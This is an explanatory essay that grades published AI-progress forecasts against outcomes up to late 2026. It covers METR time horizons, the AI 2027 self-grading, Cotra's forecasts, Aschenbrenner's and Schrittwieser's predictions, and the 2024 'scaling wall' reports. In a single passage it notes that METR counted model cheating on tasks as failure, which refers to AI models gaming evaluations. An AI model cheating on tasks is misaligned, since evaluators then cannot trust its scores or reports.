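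## Checking how trend-based AI forecasts have turned out

Few readers can check the code of a forecasting model, and hardly anyone outside Anthropic and METR can read the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Readers can instead judge a forecasting method by its record, which doesn't require understanding how the method works. But Sarma and colleagues count the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

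### Simple formulas and expert judgement

Crude statistical extrapolation made better predictions than political experts in a long-term study cited in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers. The paper suggests that AI might be predictable too, because long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been regular even though single breakthroughs were not. The cost records of other technologies support extrapolation for many products, but with large errors for the fastest-moving ones.

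A 2022 forecasting tournament that included questions on AI allows a direct comparison between people's forecasts and trend extrapolation. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

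This result supports extrapolation less than it appears to. The questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, and many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that never predicts anything unusual does well on such questions. But the AI outcomes were unusual, and both groups had given them low probabilities.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
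|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So general pessimism about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI.

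The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. They gave the four outcomes a combined probability between 2.5 and about 65 times as high, and the right figure is probably much closer to 2.5 because all four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models. The lower figure treats the outcomes as a single event and compares each group's average probability, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. The higher figure comes from multiplying each group's four probabilities together, which would be right only if the outcomes were independent.

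### One day on the MATH benchmark

A single result can also determine whether a forecast looks too high or too low. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score each June until 2025 on MATH, a benchmark his group had created. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 figure was so high. AI reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, three years earlier than the forecasters had expected.

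That result, from Google's Minerva model, came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite it as a case of forecasters overrating AI.

Extrapolation would have been little help in 2021, because researchers had tried only a few models on MATH and all had done badly. Among the contest's other three benchmarks, scores on MMLU and a video-recognition test rose faster than the forecasters expected, but scores on a test with deliberately misleading images rose more slowly.

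### METR's trend one year on

METR's time horizon had a much longer record to extrapolate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged task set that METR adopted in January 2026. Extrapolating from there at the long-run doubling time of seven months gives a forecast of 3.3 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the same tasks, according to METR (2026).

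| Method | Forecast for February 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 3.6 doublings too low |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.3 hours | 1.9 doublings too low |
| Doubling every three months | 16 hours | 0.4 doublings too high |

The seven-month trend correctly predicted that the horizon would keep growing, and it was more accurate than assuming no change. But after only one year it was 13 months behind, because it would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. Its forecast for February 2026, when the horizon reached 12 hours, was no better than that of the failed sigmoid, whose ceiling was between three and four and a half hours.

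Measurement error could explain the miss only if it was large for both models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, well above the forecast. If the true horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the forecast would rise to 5.8 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. It is more likely that growth sped up, especially since METR's later results also show fast growth.

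This comparison works only if both horizons come from the same set of tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 138 minutes on the old tasks and 214 on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.6's new one would give a doubling time of about 2.5 months, instead of about 3.5.

The table's last row shows that the accuracy of extrapolation depends on which slope the forecaster uses. That row uses the slope that Kwa and colleagues got from the 2024 models alone, which they set aside because it rested on too little data. Their decision was reasonable, but that slope turned out to be more accurate. A reader told that METR's trend has predicted progress well should therefore ask which slope the forecaster had committed to beforehand.

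A slope that is too shallow can also make a safety assessment too reassuring. METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included projecting an upper bound on performance over the next six months. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 1.8-fold, while one that doubles every three and a half months grows 3.3-fold. If the faster rate is correct, a bound based on the slower rate would be just over half as high as it should be.

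### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from the roughly five hours METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend from there gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised that estimate because recent growth might have been faster than the trend.

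By early March, Cotra had withdrawn the forecast as much too conservative, on her blog Planned Obsolescence. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 prompted the change, but she relied more on the individual results behind it. METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would have taken people weeks or months. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

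Evidence since then suggests that Cotra's January forecast was too low, but that her correction may have gone too far. METR's November results put the best horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is the 80th percentile of her January forecast. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 52 hours at the end of December. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly midway between the forecast she withdrew and the guess that replaced it. The comparison is loose because METR's task set has changed, but her January forecast looks much better now than it did in March.

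Her January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, which equals the leading score at the time, 154, plus a year's growth at the recent rate. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the score at 161, about two points below a straight line from 154 to 169. Progress that year was slightly slower than she expected as measured by the index, but much faster as measured by the time horizon.

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful for tasks of several weeks. Few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that an hour-long bug fix is, because a team can divide them into parts. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they might make progress on projects of any length. She doesn't expect this to work fully, since somebody has to understand how the parts fit together. METR already excludes tasks that are trivial to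 split, and would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Whether AI has passed 100 hours may depend on which longer projects METR thinks can be split.

Forecasts without numbers can be even harder to score. Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems that summer, she decided the prediction had clearly failed. But when she scored her ten qualitative forecasts, five months before the end of the year, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

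### The authors of AI 2027 grade their scenario

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions, so it is unusually easy to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each one, they calculated the pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. Their overall figure in February was about 65%.

The scenario came out in April 2025 and placed the transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those months by that figure, 0.65, gives 32 to 51 months, which moves the transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

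Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

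The grade for the time horizon depended on which curve counted as the prediction, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a trajectory that the forecasters' model actually produced. The published curve is the fairer test of the published forecast because readers saw it in 2025, while the model's trajectory is a better test of the model.

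The averaging method also affected the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% of the expected pace when they grouped the predictions into categories, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. For example, if one category has a single prediction at 20% and another has three at 100%, the average of the two categories is 60%, but the mean of the four predictions is 80% and their median is 100%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the categories gave the better indication.

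In August, Lifland and colleagues revised the result to roughly 70% to 90%. This rise doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up, because the list of predictions also changed. They had new data, but they also removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench prediction had been far off. They also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, but most compute growth had been on schedule, so that change probably didn't make the scenario look more accurate.

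The forecast depends on the pace chosen. Kokotajlo calculated that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. He treated the result as further support for his other methods. But he had helped to write the scenario, choose the measures and grade the results, so this was not an independent check.

One advantage of self-grading is that the forecasters know best what they meant. They also published every numerical prediction in a spreadsheet, so critics can apply different weights, and they recorded failures, such as the prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026. Still, Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare influential models with outcomes, and the gap between 58% and 84% on one set of results supports that recommendation. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues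 inferred from METR's November report adds a measure on which reality was ahead of *AI 2027* rather than behind it.

### What the wider groups of forecasters expected

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people in a survey to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most expected very capable AI soon, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

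| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
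| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and worse on real-world effects. Some of those who guessed too low on Cybench had reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its scores. For revenue, extending the trend would also have given too low a figure. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even from the correct one, about $6.4 billion, the usual assumption of two- to threefold growth gives at most $19.2 billion.

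In spring 2026, expert forecasts of the time horizon again looked too low almost immediately. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it began, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

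Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is one doubling every seven months, so the experts' median matched METR's long-run trend. The shorter doubling time since 2023, which METR had published in January, would have given about 5.8 hours. The experts were even more cautious about the longer term. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would reach eight hours by September 2027.

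The same survey covered AGI, defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts' answers imply a 40% probability by 2050 and an even chance in the late 2050s. The 2050 figure is sometimes quoted without the condition, as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

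These forecasts underestimated progress on the one question we can already check. That is some evidence that 2050 is too late, because a panel that underestimates the next few months of progress may also underestimate the next few decades. But a panelist who thought METR's tasks were a poor guide to most professional work could have raised the forecast for the 80% horizon to 10 hours and still kept 2050.

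### Judging by record or by argument

People can argue persuasively for almost any date, but a forecasting record is harder to fake. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. That might have convinced a reader in 2021, since the best models solved under 7% of the problems. Someone who had learned from earlier benchmarks how quickly scores can rise after release would have been more careful.

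A track record is most useful when the new forecast resembles the old ones. If a method has accurately predicted benchmark scores a year ahead, readers can place some trust in its forecast of next year's scores, even if they don't understand why it works. But most AI timeline claims concern more distant events of a different kind. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and forecasts of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

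Two people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ largely over how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI, so even correct benchmark forecasts would not settle which of them is right.

A method can therefore predict a measure correctly and still be wrong about a milestone. For example, someone could have predicted METR's week-long horizon exactly but wrongly inferred that AI would by now design good evaluations. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

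Track records can also mislead when people pick them out after the results are known. If 64 people guess at random whether progress will be faster or slower than the trend in each of six years, on average one of them will get all six years right. AI forecasters also revise their dates often. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, so an admirer and a critic can each quote a version that supports their view. The fair version to score is one that the forecaster published well before the outcome, with a range.

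We can judge forecasters on both their record and their arguments if they publish their reasons before the results are in. In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted the next year's scores on MATH and MMLU and listed where he expected the gains to come from. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, which is good but could be luck with only two questions. When he reviewed his reasons, he found that he had correctly expected better general-purpose models to drive most of the gain on MMLU, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. This review was more informative than the two percentiles, because the omission would affect his next forecast as well.

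Readers can use the record of past forecasts to decide how much error to allow in a current trend. METR's long-run slope missed by 1.9 doublings after one year, or about seven months at the latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Anyone who dates a one-month horizon more precisely than that needs a reason to expect a smaller error this time. The record gives no similar margin of error for the step from a one-month horizon to replacing a company's programmers, so readers still have to judge the argument for that step. Few forecasts of that kind have resolved, and one that has, Moravec's prediction of AGI by 2010, was wrong.

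## Three published claims put through the checks

Essays and news reports reach far more people than forecasting models do, but they seldom list their premises, so readers have to work them out. Three influential claims about AI progress are now old enough to compare with events. Two, from June 2024 and September 2025, predicted fast progress. The third, from November 2024, was that scaling had hit a wall.

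### Counting orders of magnitude to 2027

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He defined AGI as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He wrote that believing his forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

He counted progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year, which together would raise effective compute about tenfold a year. He added a third component, "unhobbling", for changes that let a model use abilities it already has.

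| Component | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |

Over four years, his yearly rates add up to four orders of magnitude, not five. Most of the gap closes if we count from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is nearly five years before the end of 2027. The low end of his range matters more, because three orders of magnitude would be only two-thirds of the smallest estimate for the earlier jump, and the forecast of "another jump of the same size" would fail.

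The best version of the argument is in an addendum, where Aschenbrenner says forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude rather than years. Suppose AGI needs between one and a trillion times GPT-4's effective compute, and each of the 12 orders of magnitude in that range is equally likely. Developers would cover five of them, or 42% of the range, by the end of 2027. If they then gained only one order every three years, the other seven would take until 2048. Aschenbrenner expects a slowdown after the early 2030s, since nobody can keep multiplying spending once a computing cluster costs a trillion dollars. The argument is a good reason to give this decade an unusually high share of the probability, but it doesn't support his stronger claim, "We are on course for AGI by 2027."

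The two measured trends have held so far. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, 12 to 60 times his estimate for GPT-4. That is a rise of 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude in 2.3 years, compared with the 1.2 his rate implied. His best evidence on algorithms came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2021. Whitfill and colleagues later estimated a similar rate, 3.5-fold a year, but with a very wide error range.

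Unhobbling has no such trend, although Aschenbrenner's forecast needs it to turn a chatbot into a colleague who can work alone for weeks. He shows that the gains from it were large. On a set of METR's tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 5% before its final training to 20% at release, and to nearly 40% with further training and better software around it. But the techniques he lists helped as much as multiplying compute by anywhere from 5 to over 100, depending on the technique and the task. He admits that they are hard to put on one scale, and he leaves them out of his graph of effective compute.

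But he was right about what models lacked. He thought a little reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their errors, which would let them think usefully for much longer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. He also expected models to learn to use a computer as a person does, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests that skill.

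### School years as a threshold

Aschenbrenner gets from effective compute to AGI by comparing models with children. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He reasons that another jump of the same size should produce models that can outperform people with PhDs. He estimates that AI is developing roughly three times as fast as a child. The arithmetic works, since a child takes 13 years to get from age 4 to age 17 and AI took about four. Another 13 years of growth would turn the 17-year-old into a 30-year-old researcher.

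But equal differences in age are not equal differences in ability. Nobody has shown that going from student to researcher takes as much effective compute as going from preschooler to student. If it takes 1,000 times more, the forecast date is three years later at his pace, and much later if the slowdown he expects comes first.

The labels also depend on which abilities we compare. GPT-4 beat most high-school students in exams. But a good student can work on a project for weeks, while models of GPT-4's generation had time horizons of only 2 to 15 minutes on METR's tasks. Grading the models by the length of their projects would have put GPT-4 much lower on the scale and AGI further away. Aschenbrenner's milestone is clear, but his only reason for placing it five orders of magnitude of effective compute above GPT-4 is his comparison of models with students, which he concedes is highly imperfect.

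He gives more support for the idea that ability rises with compute. He cites OpenAI's regular trend in coding scores across six orders of magnitude, and says such trends usually appear after "finding the right log-log graph". But a forecaster who chooses the graph after seeing the scores can often find one that looks straight. Lourie and colleagues also found smooth scaling on only 39% of the tasks they re-examined.

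Aschenbrenner was more careful about whether the trends would last than his slogan about straight lines suggests. He saw a real chance that progress would stall for lack of data. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and a public collection of web text held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed, which left room for roughly one doubling. He guessed that developers would find a way around the shortage, based on rumours, remarks by insiders and an analogy with how people study textbooks.

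Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection is still fair, but events since then have made the date more plausible. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with research.

AI has not yet replaced the researcher, though the forecast has another year to run. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covers only one task, and it compares two AI assistants, so it doesn't test whether AI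 can replace the researcher.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that machines would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, and that prediction is now due. He named no test, so nobody can score it exactly, but the professional-task results below favour it.

### Two benchmarks and three dates

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who dismissed AI progress with those who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020, when case numbers were low but doubling quickly. He made three predictions:

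- By mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for a full day of eight working hours.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

The first came from METR's time horizons. For breadth, he used GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on just under half the tasks.

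The argument's main strength is its short extrapolation. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, so eight hours was only 1.8 doublings away. Reaching it by mid-2026 required a doubling every six months. METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months gives late August 2026. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had just put the recent pace at one every 135 days, which gives April. Schrittwieser also needed the trend to last only nine more months. Even the crude rule that a trend lasts as long again as it already has gives a six-and-a-half-year-old trend about a 90% chance of lasting another nine months.

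In February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure. Both error ranges extend down to about five hours, but together the estimates make it likely that the best models had passed eight hours by the deadline.

Part of the margin came from METR's revision of its task set in January 2026, after Schrittwieser wrote. The revision lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 11%. If it lengthened Opus 4.6's by an amount in that range, the model's horizon on the old tasks would have been between 7.7 and 10.8 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 would have fallen just short of eight hours in February, four months before the deadline.

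Whether it came true also depends on what "work autonomously for a full day" means.

| Meaning | Best evidence | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on METR's eight-hour tasks | About 12 hours on the revised task set, February 2026 | Yes, four months early |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on those tasks | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | Not on published figures |
| Does half of the day-long tasks inside an AI company | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, November 2026 | No |

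The third meaning is closest to what most people would understand by a day's work, but METR's self-contained tasks can't support a claim about that kind of work. Schrittwieser was right about the benchmark, but his forecast was too early if "a day's work" has its ordinary meaning.

His second prediction did better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, GPT-5.4 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. GPT-5.4 was public by 10 April, when METR added it to its chart, so at least one model reached this level more than eight months before the deadline.

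Because ties count as successes, a model can score above 50% even if it loses to the experts more often than it beats them. For example, a model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45% scores 55%. But GPT-5.5 loses only 15.1%. For the experts to be ahead, it would have to win even fewer than that, so about 70% or more of the comparisons would have to be ties. Models have almost certainly caught up with experts on this benchmark.

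A high score on GDPval does not show that a model can do the jobs the benchmark samples. Epoch AI, in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), praises the care that went into the tasks but calls the use of such benchmarks to anticipate job automation fundamentally flawed. Each task comes with instructions and requires a finished piece of work, whereas people in many jobs have to decide what needs doing. In METR's November tests, models designed no useful evaluations of AI, which points to the same weakness. Even there, according to Newsroom America, models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Claude Opus 5.5.

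The word "exponential" doesn't suit GDPval either. OpenAI's paper on the benchmark described the improvement as roughly linear, and a share of comparisons can't keep doubling. Schrittwieser needed only a small further rise, so the wrong curve didn't affect his prediction. It would matter more for his third prediction, because a score near 85% has little room left to rise. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the test that avoids this ceiling by comparing models with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 1866 points, nine ahead of the next model, so judges would prefer its work over the next model's about 51% of the time. The ranking shows which model is better, but checking in 2027 how often models outperform experts requires counting their wins over experts, without ties.

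### The wall of November 2024

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote that these models had reached the point of diminishing returns.

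People drew a narrow conclusion from these reports, that larger pretraining runs no longer brought gains like those of earlier generations, and a broad one, that AI progress would therefore stall.

The narrow claim had a good argument behind it. Each further order of magnitude costs about ten times as much, the supply of text was running short, and three companies seemed to have run into the same problem separately. But scaling laws already predict diminishing returns, so the reports counted against them only if Orion's loss was higher than predicted. OpenAI published neither Orion's loss nor the training compute needed to predict it.

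GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If Orion used ten times as much as GPT-4, its increase was only a little over half as large in orders of magnitude. Under the published Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's own scale cuts the reducible loss by 29%, and a 70-fold increase cuts it by 47%. Orion could therefore have matched the scaling law exactly and still disappointed its developers.

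OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By August, Greenblatt had seen no very large jump in ability from any of several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's. This is the closest thing to public confirmation of the narrow claim, but it is indirect, because these models differed in much more than pretraining size and a gain can be worth having without being very large. Up to that point, the reports were broadly right about what users would notice. People outside the companies still don't know whether the scaling law for loss had failed.

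The broad claim depends on larger pretraining runs being the only important source of progress. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Reuters reported that developers were now turning to methods that use more computation when a model answers. The claim turned an accurate report about one method into a forecast about the whole field, with no check on whether another method could replace it.

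The doubling time of METR's horizon has shortened, whereas it would have lengthened if progress had stalled. Greenblatt put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, or 110 days, according to Faisal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, and 21 months later the best models reached about 40 hours. That is 5.3 doublings, though changes in the task set make the exact number uncertain.

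The public time horizons alone show that the predicted stall did not happen in the two years after the reports. Mowshowitz notes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic.

Someone could still make the weaker claim that progress stalls on work that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so this claim is harder to refute. The improvement in designing evaluations is some evidence against it. The weaker claim also differs from the one people made in 2024, and its defenders would have to say what result would prove them wrong.

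### Right and wrong for the wrong reasons

The narrow claim about pretraining turned out roughly right, although the reports gave no measure that readers could check. Schrittwieser's prediction about experts came true on GDPval, but he gave no argument that the benchmark represents whole jobs. Aschenbrenner will also have been right if an AI does an AI researcher's whole job by the end of 2027, but his comparison of AI models with schoolchildren still wouldn't be a reason to expect that.

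Better arguments have also led to wrong forecasts. Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. They included a measure, a threshold, a date and a cause for the faster growth they required: a large expansion of reinforcement learning together with larger training runs. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short, and models took another six months to reach eight hours.

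Kwa and colleagues addressed all four premises, and their forecast missed in the other direction. Their trend, extended from o3 at 207 days per doubling, reaches 40 hours in October 2027, but METR reported horizons of about that length in November 2026. Because they had published the doubling time, readers can see that the premise of a constant growth rate failed when growth sped up. The table applies the same four premises to the three influential claims, with the narrow and broad versions of the wall claim on separate rows.

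| Claim | Measure tracks the milestone | Right curve | Trend lasts long enough | Threshold | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2027 (Aschenbrenner) | Assumed, with some support from benchmarks | Supported for compute and algorithms, missing for unhobbling | Partly supported, with the data shortage acknowledged | Clear milestone, but its level assumed from school ages | Not yet due; the measured trends have held |
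| A day's work and expert parity in 2026 (Schrittwieser) | Assumed | Supported for time horizon, weak for GDPval | Supported over a short distance | Stated | Right on both benchmarks, too early for a day's work inside a company |
| Larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains | Missing, because nobody published the loss | Assumed | Partly supported by cost and the shortage of text | Missing | Broadly right about large jumps up to August 2025, unproven for loss |
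| AI progress will stall | Missing | Missing | Assumed, and wrong about other methods | Missing | Wrong |
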